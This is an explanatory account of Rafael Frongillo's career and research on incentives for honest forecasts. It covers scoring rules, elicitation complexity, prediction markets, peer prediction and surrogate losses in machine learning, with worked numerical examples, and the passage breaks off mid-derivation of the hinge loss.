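# Rafael Frongillo's career and research on incentives for honest forecasts

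## Doctoral work at Berkeley and a general theory of truthful reporting, to 2013

Rafael Frongillo is a theoretical computer scientist and an associate professor at the University of Colorado Boulder. He works mainly on information elicitation, the design of payments or scores that make it in a person's interest to report private information truthfully. According to CU Boulder's page *Rafael Frongillo*, his research lies between theoretical machine learning and economics. The two fields are connected because a learning algorithm minimises a loss function, which measures prediction error, and reversing the sign of a score for human forecasters gives a loss function.

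### From chaotic maps to Berkeley

Frongillo's first published paper, from 2008, was about chaotic systems, not forecasts. He was at Cornell, and he wrote it with the mathematicians Sarah Day of the College of William and Mary and Rodrigo Treviño of the University of Maryland. *Algorithms for Rigorous Entropy Bounds and Symbolic Dynamics* described a way to prove by computer that a system has at least a certain level of chaos, measured by topological entropy, the rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with time. The method picks out separate patches of the space in which the system moves, uses topology to prove that real trajectories visit the patches in certain orders, and counts those orders. At least one real trajectory follows each order counted, so the count gives a lower bound. The algorithms also allow for rounding error, so the bound is proven. For the Hénon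 map, a much-studied rule for moving points around the plane, the bound was 0.4320, which means the number of distinguishable trajectories grows by a factor of at least about 1.54 per step.

He continued this research on the side. Frongillo and Treviño (2010) automated another part of such proofs in *Efficient Automation of Index Pairs in Computational Conley Index Theory*. In his solo paper *Topological Entropy Bounds for Hyperbolic Plateaus of the Hénon Map*, Frongillo (2012) proved bounds for 43 regions of the map's parameters. In 2019 he and Day extended the 2008 method again in *Sofic Shifts via Conley Index Theory*.

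Frongillo did his doctorate in computer science at Berkeley under Christos Papadimitriou, supported by an NDSEG Fellowship, a US Department of Defense award for graduate students. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents* (2013), he calls Jake Abernethy his "deputy advisor" and thanks Day for advice and support that continued through his long silences. The acknowledgments also record a summer at Cornell hosted by Éva Tardos, an internship at Google, and a visit to NICTA, an Australian research centre, in Canberra, where Mark Reid and Robert Williamson became collaborators. Nicolas Lambert, who had already studied which statistics one can pay people to report honestly, met him only once but shaped many of the problems in the thesis by email. Ian Kash at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, helped him most, and three of the dissertation's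 five main chapters come from their joint work.

### Paying for honest forecasts

The dissertation opens with a parable in which Marguerite, who runs the 23 weather stations of New York State, decides to tie half of each stationmaster's salary to forecast accuracy. For the chance of rain, she pays $50 times the probability the stationmaster gave to the actual outcome, so a 70% forecast earns $35 if it rains and $15 if it doesn't. Soon after she reveals the formula, nearly every forecast is 0% or 100%.

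The stationmasters have calculated that exaggerating raises their expected pay. If one believes rain is 20% likely, reporting 0% earns $50 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, for an average of $40. The honest report earns $40 on a dry day and $10 on a wet one, for an average of $34. Expected pay is a straight line in the reported probability, so it is highest at one end. Only a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is exactly 50% has no reason to exaggerate.

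Marguerite also pays a $30 bonus for a rainfall figure within 0.1 inches of the truth. With this bonus, almost a third of the "100% chance of rain" forecasts come with a prediction of zero inches. A forecaster could report both if they thought a dry day had a 40% chance and the other 60% was spread thinly over many possible amounts. Rain would then be more likely than not, but zero would still be the most likely single amount.

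Her remedy is to use squared error, so the forecaster now loses $50 × (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 20% and reports it honestly loses $32 if it rains and $2 if it does not, or $8 on average. Reporting 0% would lose $50 if it rains and nothing if it does not, or $10 on average, and reporting 50% would lose $12.50 either way. In general, a forecaster with belief q expects to lose 50(p − q)² + 50q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p = q, so an honest report minimizes the expected loss.

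A score of this kind is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports their true belief. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Glenn Brier proposed squared error in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score two years later. Good's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability suffers an infinite loss if it happens.

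Proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of mistake. These differences matter even when honesty is optimal in theory, because real forecasters are not perfectly rational and have motives that no model captures. Someone who buys forecasts may also want the penalties to match the losses that bad forecasts cause. Frongillo therefore set out to describe all the truthful schemes in a given setting.

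### Why the rules come from convex functions

For scoring rules the answer was largely known. John McCarthy saw in 1956 that every proper rule comes from a convex function, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl, and Leonard Savage worked the idea out in 1971. For a yes-or-no event the formula is

S(p, x) = G(p) + G′(p)(x − p),

where G is convex and G′ is its slope. A forecaster with belief q expects x to be q on average, so a report of p earns G(p) + G′(p)(q − p) in expectation. That is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A bowl never dips below its tangent lines. The most the forecaster can expect is therefore G(q), and reporting q achieves it.

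Marguerite's penalty fits this pattern with G(p) = −50p(1 − p). At a belief of 0.2, G is −8, which matches the $8 expected penalty for an honest report. The tangent at p = 0 has slope −50 and equals −10 at a belief of 0.2, which matches the $10 expected penalty for reporting 0%. Her original scheme fails the tangent test. Its expected payoff for honest reports, 50(p² + (1 − p)²), is also convex, but at 0.2 the payoff line for a report of 0.2 has slope −30 while the curve has slope −60. The line therefore crosses the curve instead of touching it, and a forecaster whose belief is slightly above 0.2 expects to earn more by reporting 0.2 than by reporting honestly.

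The converse also holds. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the forecaster's belief. If honesty is always best, the expected score from honest reporting at each belief is the highest value among these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

McCarthy gave a more intuitive reason, which is that looking at free evidence should never hurt a forecaster. Suppose the forecaster's belief is 20%, and checking a barometer will move it to either 0% or 40%, with equal probability. Without checking, the expected penalty is $8. After checking, it is either $0 or $12, which averages $6. If G curved the other way, the forecaster would earn more on average by not checking.

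### Properties and prediction markets

People often need only a property of a probability distribution, which is a summary such as its mean, median or variance. A property is elicitable if some loss function has its lowest expected value exactly at the property's true value. Marguerite's trouble with rainfall was partly that she had never said which property she wanted. The bonus for landing within 0.1 inches rewards reporting something close to the most likely value. When she switched to a bonus based on relative error, the best report became a skewed sort of median that favours high figures. Scoring by squared error rewards reporting the mean.

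Not every property is elicitable. If one report is best under two different beliefs, it must also be best under any blend of them, because expected scores blend in the same proportions. Many plausible summaries violate conditions like this. Using their extension of the theory to properties, Frongillo and Kash settled an open question by showing that the smallest interval containing a given share of the probability is not elicitable.

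Expected values are the best-behaved case, and Frongillo settled it with Abernethy. A property is linear if its value for a blend of two distributions is the same blend of its two values, as holds for any mean. Abernethy and Frongillo (2012), in *A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties*, showed that every proper scoring rule for such a property amounts to a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. If r is the reported mean and x the outcome, the loss is

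G(x) − G(r) − G′(r)(x − r),

up to an extra amount that depends on the outcome and not on the report. With G(r) = r² this is squared error. With G(r) = r log r it becomes a lopsided loss that punishes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size. A forecaster who expects two inches of rain with probability 20%, and otherwise none, should report 0.4 inches under either.

Savage had reached much the same form forty years earlier, and in the dissertation Frongillo calls the basic link between scoring rules and Bregman divergences "far from groundbreaking". His version is more general, since nearly all the earlier proofs needed smooth functions. The formula does not cover some of the ways a score can behave at the edge of the range of possible reports.

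The 2012 paper also connected these scores to prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payoffs depend on a future event, so prices can be read as forecasts. If a contract pays $1 when it rains, a trader who puts the chance of rain at 30% expects to profit by buying below 30 cents or selling above. Such markets stall when few people want to trade. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was a market maker, a central party, often an algorithm, that always quotes a price and trades with everyone. In his market scoring rule, the market maker posts a probability that anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

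Suppose the posted chance of rain is 50%, forecasts are scored by Marguerite's squared error, and a trader who believes the chance is 20% moves the forecast there. If the day is dry, the penalty falls from $12.50 to $2, and the trader collects $10.50. If it rains, the penalty rises to $32, and the trader pays $19.50. The trader expects to make $4.50 on average, and no other move would do better. However many people trade, the intermediate scores cancel, so the market maker pays only the difference between the opening and closing penalties, which is at most $12.50.

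Hanson showed that, for the logarithmic score, his market is equivalent to one where people buy ordinary contracts at prices that rise with demand. Abernethy and Frongillo proved a strong equivalence of this kind between automated market makers and scoring rules for linear properties. This result matters because a market on a complicated event can rarely list every outcome. The final ranking of ten teams has 3,628,800 possible orders, but a market maker can sell just 45 contracts, one for each pair of teams. The prices then give expected values rather than a full distribution.

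Frongillo gives a neat example of what one gains by choosing the rule to fit the purpose. A firm wants to compress a stream of m characters and pays $1 for each bit it stores. The best code depends on how often each character occurs, and a wrong guess about the frequencies adds some number of wasted bits per character. The firm opens a market with the logarithmic score, starts it at its own guess, and multiplies all payouts by a number α. On average the traders together earn α times the reduction in waste per character. The firm's expected bill is then

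m × (unavoidable bits) + (m − α) × (waste under the final forecast) + α × (waste under the opening guess).

If α equals m, the middle term disappears. The firm then pays the same whether the crowd forecasts well or badly, because bad traders lose exactly enough to cover the extra storage. With a smaller α, the firm keeps part of the benefit of a good forecast but gives up part of the insurance. The last chapter of the dissertation examines what prices in these markets mean when traders disagree.

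### One theorem for forecasts and auctions

In the dissertation's second parable, a man named Ed tries to give 40 bushels of rice a month to a poor village. He asks each family what it needs, finds that the requests total 80 bushels, and halves them all. The next month, the requests total 160. When he caps requests at one bushel per family, the families split up into smaller ones. Ed's problem belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules, such as those for auctions, under which people do best by revealing their private preferences.

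Economists had built that theory with convex functions as well, largely without reference to the work on scoring rules. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, put the two under one theorem. A person has private information t, called a type, and reports t′. The reward is A(t′, t). The main assumption is that for any fixed report the reward is a straight-line function of the true type (a flat plane, if the type has several dimensions). Honesty is then optimal for every type if and only if there is a convex function G such that

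A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t − t′),

where d is a subgradient of G at t′, the slope of a line that touches G there and never rises above it. At a smooth point that is the ordinary slope. At a corner several slopes will do.

For a forecaster, the type is a probability distribution, and the formula reduces to the one McCarthy and Savage found. In an auction, the type is what the item is worth to the bidder, and the slope of the reward line is the quantity of the item the bidder receives. If the highest rival bid is $60, a lower bid loses and has slope 0, while a higher bid wins and has slope 1. G is convex only if the slope never falls as the bid rises, so raising a bid must never turn a win into a loss. Roger Myerson found this condition in 1981.

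The price follows from G. If a losing bidder pays nothing, G is zero for values up to $60 and then rises dollar for dollar. Someone who values the item at $80 must therefore gain $20, which means paying $60, the rival's bid, as in a second-price auction. A bidder who values the item at $50 but bids $70 wins, pays $60 and is $10 worse off for lying. If the seller charged winners their own bids, the honest bidder at $80 would gain nothing and would do better to bid $61. The same argument works with several bidders, because the theorem can be applied to each bidder in turn with the other bids held fixed.

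The proof is hardly longer than the tangent-line argument above. In the dissertation Frongillo concedes that the characterisation is "in some sense vacuous", because being a subgradient is almost the definition of what truthfulness requires. It is useful because results about auctions can be applied to forecasts, and vice versa. Aaron Archer and Robert Kleinberg had developed a technique for auctions in which the possible types have gaps between them. The same technique applies when an employer is sure that a forecaster's belief is a bell curve, or that people think only in whole percentage points. It shows that ruling out every other belief allows no new scoring rules, because any rule that is proper on the restricted set extends to a rule that is proper on all mixtures of the beliefs in that set. A result about local deviations also carries over, so it is enough to check that a forecaster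 cannot gain by misreporting slightly.

The theorem also covers cases that are neither forecasts nor auctions. A manager may ask an expert how each of several projects would turn out, then choose one and never learn about the others. Ordinary scoring rules fail here because the expert's report influences which prediction is tested. Kash and Yiling Chen had worked out the right scores from scratch in 2011, and the same scores follow directly from the general theorem. Part of the score is divided by the probability that the manager chooses the project being scored.

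A conference version of the paper dates from when Frongillo and Kash both worked at Microsoft Research, but the final version did not appear in *Games and Economic Behavior* until 2021. By then they had moved the general treatment of properties elsewhere and kept only the case with finitely many possible reports. The theorem substantially extends what was known about scoring rules but adds only a little on auctions. Frongillo and Kash call their contribution to mechanism design, which consists chiefly of simpler proofs, "more modest".

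Frongillo applied the general theorem to quantum physics, a setting it was not designed for, in *Quantum Information Elicitation*, which he presented at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2023. In this setting, the expert's belief is a quantum mixed state, represented by a matrix. Nobody can sample from such a state directly. One must choose a measurement, and the measurement determines the odds. In one of his examples, the same state gives odds of 1/6 and 5/6 under one measurement and 1/3 and 2/3 under another. The person paying for the report must therefore choose a measurement as well as a score, and may let the measurement depend on the report.

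The probability of each result is still a linear function of the matrix, so the expected score is too, and the characterisation follows as a corollary. Robin Blume-Kohout had already given an informal argument for it. One simple scheme is to fix a measurement detailed enough to identify any state and apply an ordinary scoring rule to its results, but for a matrix with n rows that takes at least n² possible results. Frongillo also studied a scheme that needs only n. Any such matrix can be described by a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and a weight for each (its eigenvalues), and the weights add up to one like probabilities. The buyer measures along the directions that the expert reported and scores the reported weights as if they were a weather forecast. Frongillo proved that if the underlying scoring rule is proper, the expert cannot raise the expected score by misreporting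 the directions, even though doing so changes the measurement. Blume-Kohout and Patrick Hayden had earlier reached some of the same results.

Asking for only part of the matrix is harder. The eigenvectors are elicitable on their own, but the eigenvalues and the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the state is, are not. A property's elicitation complexity is the smallest number of reported values from which one can compute it, provided those values are themselves elicitable. For the eigenvalues and the entropy, this number is as large as for the entire matrix.

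## Postdoctoral years at Microsoft Research and Harvard, 2013 to 2015, and the work that grew from them

Between his doctorate and his move to Boulder, Frongillo held postdoctoral posts at Microsoft Research New York and at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS). CU Boulder names both posts but gives no dates. *Elicitation for Aggregation*, by Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014), lists him at Harvard, and he was still a postdoc there on July 10, 2015, when Harvard CRCS announced his job at Boulder in *Postdoc Rafael M. Frongillo appointed Assistant Professor of Computer Science* (2015). He therefore almost certainly went to Microsoft first, after finishing his dissertation in the fall of 2013, but the exact dates of both posts are uncertain.

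### Market prices as a learning algorithm

The price in a prediction market changes with every trade, so it is not obvious which price to take as the crowd's forecast. Frongillo studied this question with Mark Reid and Nicolás Della Penna in 2012, and their paper became chapter 6 of his dissertation.

In their model, traders arrive one at a time, at random, from a population whose beliefs do not change. Each trades with an automated market maker, which then adjusts its price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins, and the traders are Kelly bettors, meaning that they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth W who puts the candidate's chance at p and faces a price of π buys

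W(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, or sells if the number is negative. At a price of 50 cents, a trader with $1 and a belief of 70% buys 0.8 contracts.

The market maker sets the market's liquidity, a number b, which affects how far this purchase moves the price. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, the new price is 69 cents if b is 1 and 52 cents if b is 10. If the next trader also has $1 but puts the probability at 30%, the price falls to 26 cents when b is 1 and to just under 50 cents when b is 10.

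These updates have the same form as stochastic mirror descent, a standard method for training learning algorithms. The method updates a running estimate using one random data point at a time, shifting it in the direction that lowers the loss on that point. Frongillo shows that a trade is such a step, with the price as the estimate and the trader as the data point. Higher liquidity means smaller steps. If the traders are Kelly bettors whose wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, the loss is lowest when the price equals their mean belief. The match is exact only if the market maker holds the price fixed during each trade and changes it afterwards, whereas Hanson's market maker raises the price as the trader buys.

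The latest estimate in mirror descent is often poor because it depends too heavily on the last few data points. The average of all the estimates has a much better guarantee, which suggests averaging market prices too. In the example with b = 1, the prices of 69 and 26 cents average about 48 cents, which is close to the two traders' mean belief of 50%, though neither price is close on its own. The theory also suggests that a market maker who wants the price itself to settle should raise liquidity in proportion to the square root of the number of trades.

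The dissertation tests this on data from a Princeton election survey, in which people estimated the probability that one of two candidates would win each of the 50 US states. Each simulated market drew its traders' beliefs at random from the answers for one state. Each trader had one unit of wealth, and each run lasted 100 trades. Every state had 20 runs at each of nine liquidity settings between 1 and 50, and the dissertation plots the results for settings of 1, 3 and 10. Error was the squared distance from the mean belief.

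The 2,717 answers for "State 9" averaged 26% and varied widely. With liquidity at 1, the average price was a much more reliable guide to mean belief than the latest price. The latest price did better only with liquidity at 10, and then only early in trading. One likely reason is that every market opened at 50%, and the first prices weigh heavily in a running average early on. In "State 11", where most people gave figures near 90%, the average lost much of its advantage. The pattern was similar in the other states. The average price was much better where opinion was divided, and the latest price was better where people mostly agreed. These results show only how well a price recovers what traders think, which may be wrong, and the simulated traders never updated their beliefs in response to the price.

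Frongillo and Reid then studied a market in which the same traders return repeatedly, in *Convergence Analysis of Prediction Markets via Randomized Subspace Descent* (2015). Each trade adjusts one trader's holdings and so solves one block of a larger optimisation problem. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) applies and extends this kind of analysis. For a broad class of markets, the expected distance from the optimum shrinks geometrically with the number of trades, and in experiments the theory accurately predicted the speed of convergence.

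Reid and Frongillo also worked on mixability, a property of some loss functions. When a loss function is mixable, a forecaster who combines many experts' predictions can keep their total loss within a fixed amount of the best expert's, however long the forecasting goes on. In *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2015), they and two colleagues extended mixability from the usual logarithmic measure of uncertainty to a large family of convex ones.

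### How many numbers a property takes

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the standard example of a property that is not elicitable. A forecaster who is certain the outcome will be 0 should report a variance of 0, and so should one who is certain it will be 1. If variance were elicitable, then by the blending rule 0 would also be the best report under an even mixture of the two beliefs, but the variance of that mixture is 0.25.

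Two reports solve the problem. One asks for the mean, r₁, and the mean square, r₂, and charges squared error on each:

(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)².

The best reports, r₁ and r₂, are the true averages of y and y², and the variance is r₂ − r₁². For the even mixture, both reports are 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, Frongillo and Kash (2018) argued that asking how many elicited numbers are needed to compute a property is more useful than asking whether the property is elicitable, since the full distribution determines every property. In machine learning, that number is how many quantities an algorithm must fit to the data. The work first appeared at a conference in 2015, and *Biometrika* published the final version in 2021.

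Without restrictions, every property would have a complexity of 1, because a single real number has infinitely many digits, enough to encode a whole distribution. Frongillo and Kash therefore count only identifiable reports. A report of k numbers is identifiable if there are k equations that hold on average exactly when the report is right. For the mean, the equation is y − r = 0, where y is the outcome and r is the report.

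Their main bounds concern the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that a forecaster can achieve under a given loss function. Under squared error the best report is the mean, and the Bayes risk is the variance. The upper bound says that if the best report consists of k numbers, k + 1 are enough to obtain the Bayes risk. One asks for the usual report r and also for a, the loss that the forecaster expects it to incur. It would be a mistake to score a by squared error, because the forecaster could then choose r to make the loss predictable instead of small. For a variance above zero, a charge that works is

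(y − r)²/a + log a.

Whatever a is, the best r is the mean, and once r is the mean, the best a is the variance.

In many cases, the lower bound is also k + 1 numbers. Any elicitable report that determines the Bayes risk must also determine the best report under the original loss, so a report that gives the variance must also give the mean. One identifiable number supplies only one equation, which is needed to fix the mean. Distributions with the same mean can have different variances, so variance takes exactly two numbers.

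Similar bounds apply to several measures of financial risk. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, requires at most two numbers. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed this, and their result inspired the general bound. Other properties require as many numbers as the full distribution. For a possibly loaded die, the sum of the squared probabilities, which measures how predictable a roll is, requires five.

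The mode, or most likely value, is even harder to elicit. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that no finite number of identifiable reports is enough to determine it. A report of k numbers imposes only k equations on the distribution. If the distribution has enough narrow peaks of nearly equal height, one can shift probability between them without changing the report, until a different peak is the highest.

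A common substitute for the mode is the midpoint of the modal interval, the interval of a fixed width most likely to contain the outcome. Marguerite's bonus for a rainfall figure within 0.1 inches of the truth rewards reporting this midpoint. Krisztina Dearborn and Frongillo showed that computing the midpoint also requires infinitely many identifiable numbers. They also noted that in an earlier simulation by Claudio Heinrich, the midpoint calculated from a sample was a poor estimate even of the true midpoint when the interval was narrow.

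The latest result settles a conjecture that Frongillo and Kash made in 2015 about central moments. The nth central moment is the average of (y − mean)ⁿ, so the variance is the second. One can calculate the nth central moment from the averages of y, y² and so on up to yⁿ, which takes n reports, and Frongillo and Kash conjectured that fewer would not be enough. Jia proved this in October 2026, in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, with help from OpenAI's Codex. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, therefore takes exactly three reports, and kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, takes exactly four.

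Two equations are enough to identify the mean and the nth central moment together, for any n, because the nth central moment is a linear function of the distribution once the mean is fixed. But that function changes with the mean, and a single loss function has to work for every mean. Jia shows that this forces the report to have n dimensions. Paying someone to reveal the fourth central moment therefore takes a report of four numbers, even though two equations are enough to check a claim about it. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique best report and depends on a single observation.

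### Scoring against more than one observation

*Elicitation for Aggregation* had already shown that a second observation can be useful. In its opening example, Bob puts the chance of rain at 80% and Carol puts it at 10%. To combine these forecasts sensibly, their client Alice needs to know that Bob spent the day studying radar images and Carol glanced outside.

For example, suppose a coin's bias is at first equally likely to take any value. One expert has seen no flips, and another has seen four heads and four tails. Both put the chance of heads at 50%, so the buyer can't distinguish them with a score based on a single flip. But they disagree about whether the next two flips will match. The expert who has seen no flips puts the chance at 2/3, because the coin may be heavily biased, while the other puts it at 6/11. If the buyer will see two flips, they can use proper scoring rules to elicit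 both the chance of heads and the chance of a match. Frongillo and colleagues proved that the buyer can work out from these answers what evidence each expert has, and then make the forecast that someone with all the evidence would make.

Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, turned the idea into a general theory. With two independent observations y₁ and y₂, variance takes only one report, scored by

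(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)².

Half the squared difference between two independent observations, ½(y₁ − y₂)², equals the variance on average. In the even mixture of 0 and 1, the observations differ half the time, so this quantity averages 0.25. The argument against eliciting variance no longer applies, because two independent draws from the mixture can be 0 and 1, while someone who is certain of either outcome expects two identical draws.

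The savings can be much larger. The sum of a die's squared probabilities is the chance that two rolls match, so eliciting it from two rolls takes one report instead of five. But Casalaina-Martin and colleagues showed that no loss function can directly elicit the fourth central moment from only two observations.

The method needs real repetitions, such as replications of an experiment, so it doesn't work for one-off events such as tomorrow's rain. When fitting a model to data, one can sometimes use neighbouring data points in place of repetitions. In one of their examples, fitting the variance directly in this way worked much better than fitting the mean and mean square separately. *Elicitability* (2025) gives a related rule for an expert's beliefs about a hidden quantity. If n observations from an experiment are enough to elicit the expert's mean, 2n are enough to elicit the variance.

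### Paying for opinions that nobody can check

Peer prediction pays people for reports such as essay grades or photo labels by comparing them with other people's reports instead of with outcomes. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match, so they can collect the full payment by both giving the same answer every time. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh fixed this for yes-or-no questions by subtracting a penalty when answers match on unrelated tasks.

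Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to questions with any number of answers. Frongillo's co-authors were Victor Shnayder and David Parkes of Harvard and Arpit Agarwal of the Indian Institute of Science. Suppose two people label photos of apes, monkeys and leopards. Their scheme, Correlated Agreement, works as follows:

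1. Both people label photos A, B and C.
2. The organiser secretly picks one photo, say A, as the bonus task. If the two labels for A are compatible, each person gains $1.
3. The organiser compares the first person's label for B with the second person's label for C. If those are compatible, each person loses $1.

Two labels are compatible if they occur together more often on the same photo than on different photos. Suppose the frequencies for honest labels are these:

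| Labels | Same photo | Different photos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape and ape | 15% | 6.25% | +8.75 |
| Monkey and monkey | 15% | 6.25% | +8.75 |
| Ape and monkey (either order) | 16% | 12.5% | +3.5 |
| Leopard and leopard | 46% | 25% | +21 |
| Leopard and either of the others (either order) | 8% | 50% | −42 |

Every pair of labels is compatible except leopard with ape and leopard with monkey. Two people who label honestly expect to earn 42 cents each, the sum of the positive differences. No other way of labelling can earn more, because honest labelling earns every positive difference and none of the negative ones. Two people who label everything "leopard" gain $1 on the bonus photo and lose it on the other two.

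A direct extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would count only identical labels as a match. An honest pair would then expect 38.5 cents, but they could raise that to 42 cents by agreeing to call every monkey an ape.

Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategy earns more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the photos earns less. The guarantee holds with as few as two people and three tasks. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. Under Correlated Agreement, for example, calling every monkey an ape also earns 42 cents. The researchers proved that no scheme of the same type can avoid such ties if it relies only on which pairs of labels are compatible.

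The guarantee assumes that the tasks are statistically alike, that people cannot tell which one is the bonus task, and that they care about their reports only because of the payment. The theory doesn't cover a restaurant reviewer who wants to help a friend's business, or people who coordinate on something irrelevant that they can all see, such as the first word of an essay.

The organiser must also know which labels are compatible. With many tasks, they can split the tasks in half and use the reports on each half to decide which labels count as compatible on the other. Honest reporting is then, with high probability, within a small margin of the best strategy.

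They checked whether the extension mattered using 325,523 grades that students gave one another on 104 questions in 17 online courses. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. This supports the case for Correlated Agreement over exact matching, but nobody paid these students under either scheme, so the data don't measure how people would respond to the incentives.

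In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) questioned the assumption, common to most of this research, that people see only as much as they report. A grader may have to choose between "high" and "low", but their impression of an essay is much finer than that. Frongillo and his coauthors modelled the impression as a number, the essay's quality plus the grader's own error, with both following bell curves centred on zero. The teacher asks graders to report "high" if the number is above some threshold.

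Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the payment scheme is output agreement. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should say "high", but thinks there is only a 48% chance that another grader's impression is above 0.1, so saying "low" pays better. As borderline graders switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13 and then 0.16, until everyone says "low" about everything. Only a threshold of exactly zero avoids this, and even the slightest error starts the same drift up or down.

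Dasgupta and Ghosh's penalty reverses the drift. If the threshold is 0.5, about 64% of all impressions fall below it, but a grader whose impression is exactly 0.5 sees about a 58% chance that a peer's is lower. Saying "low" therefore earns this grader 58 cents on average, minus a 64-cent penalty, for a net loss of 6 cents. Saying "high" earns 42 cents minus a 36-cent penalty, for a net gain of 6 cents. Borderline graders switch to "high", and the threshold falls towards zero, where it is stable. The grades stay informative, but half the essays fail regardless of the teacher's intended standard. The more elaborate Robust Bayesian Truth Serum and Determinant-based Mutual Information mechanisms behave the same way in this model.

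Frongillo and colleagues propose asking graders for "low", "medium" or "high", paying them by Correlated Agreement, and then converting the answers to pass or fail. The teacher can make more thresholds stable by adjusting which labels count as compatible and the payments for them, at least when graders' impressions follow a bell curve. The evidence is mathematical and numerical, and it is not yet known how quickly real graders would drift.

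Correlated Agreement has also come up in the design of prediction markets. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) considered peer prediction for checking the evidence traders submit to support their forecasts. They decided against it because the people checking the evidence could also be trading, and the usual guarantees do not straightforwardly apply in that case. In their design, a large language model checks the evidence, and traders can stake money to dispute the result.

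## The Boulder research group and the design of loss functions, 2015 to 2026

Frongillo became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2015. In 2016 he founded the Colorado Data Science Team, a club and course in which students work on real prediction problems and enter machine-learning competitions. CU Boulder listed him as the course's instructor as recently as spring 2026. In 2021 he won a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for promising early-career faculty, worth about $500,000 over five years. CU Boulder gave him its Provost's Faculty Achievement Award for Pre-Tenure Faculty in 2022. He has been a tenured associate professor since August 19, 2024, according to CU Connections' *Tenure list* (2024), though his department page calls him both an associate and an assistant professor.

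In *Frongillo to design learning algorithms and economic mechanisms to improve predictions*, CU Boulder's announcement of his CAREER award, Frongillo explained that hiring a forecaster and training a computer pose the same mathematical problem. A firm needs a contract that pays more for better forecasts. For an algorithm, he said, "the contract becomes a loss function". He also imagined people earning spare cash by uploading data that improve forecasts, much as they now do by driving passengers.

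### Students and collaborators

Frongillo and Bo Waggoner, who works on prediction markets and privacy, are the two faculty members of Boulder's algorithmic economics group. Jessie Finocchiaro, who had degrees in mathematics and computer science from Florida Southern College, began her doctorate under Frongillo in 2017 and says she also worked "unofficially" with Waggoner. She finished in 2022 and became a postdoc under Yiling Chen at Harvard, in the research centre where Frongillo had been. In 2024 she became an assistant professor at Boston College.

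Waggoner and Frongillo jointly advised Enrique "Rick" Nueve, a former machine-learning engineer at Argonne National Laboratory who worked as a data scientist for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago during his doctorate. He took leave in 2025 for an internship at Apple and planned to defend his thesis in spring 2026. CU Boulder's *Algorithmic Economics Group* lists Anish Thilagar, Dhamma Kimpara, Drona Khurana and Mary Monroe among its students in spring 2025. It does not match students with advisers, but all four have written papers with Frongillo.

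Gabriel Andrade, a former member of the group, worked with Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras on what happens when players repeat a game and each uses a learning algorithm to adjust their strategy. Frongillo had first written about this at Berkeley in 2010, with Papadimitriou and three others. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) showed that play can be arbitrarily complex instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by switching strategy alone. This is true even in games that a simple table of payoffs describes completely. Their *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2023) showed that a game between learning algorithms can carry out any computation that a computer program can. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, so none can tell whether arbitrary learning players will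 ever reach a given outcome.

### What a surrogate loss does

Frongillo's work at Boulder mainly concerns problems where a computer must choose from a finite list of answers, such as whether an email is spam. The obvious measure of failure is classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but it is hard to minimise directly. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time. Most small adjustments change no answers, so the error stays flat, which doesn't show which adjustments would help, and it jumps when an answer changes. Finding the numbers that minimise the error is typically NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

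The usual solution is to minimise a surrogate loss. The model outputs a number u, and a link function turns u into an answer, for example "spam" if u is positive and "legitimate" if it is negative. If the surrogate is convex, training can follow the slope down to the lowest point, but that point may correspond to the wrong answer. A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it on more and more data leads to the best predictions under the original loss.

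The best-known surrogate is the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − uy),

where y is 1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate message. At u = 1, the loss is 0 if the message is spam and 2 if it isn't. At u = −1, it is the other way round. At these two points, then, the hinge loss is exactly twice the classification error.

Suppose a message has a 70% chance of being spam. Between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

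0.7(1 − u) + 0.3(1 + u) = 1 − 0.4u,

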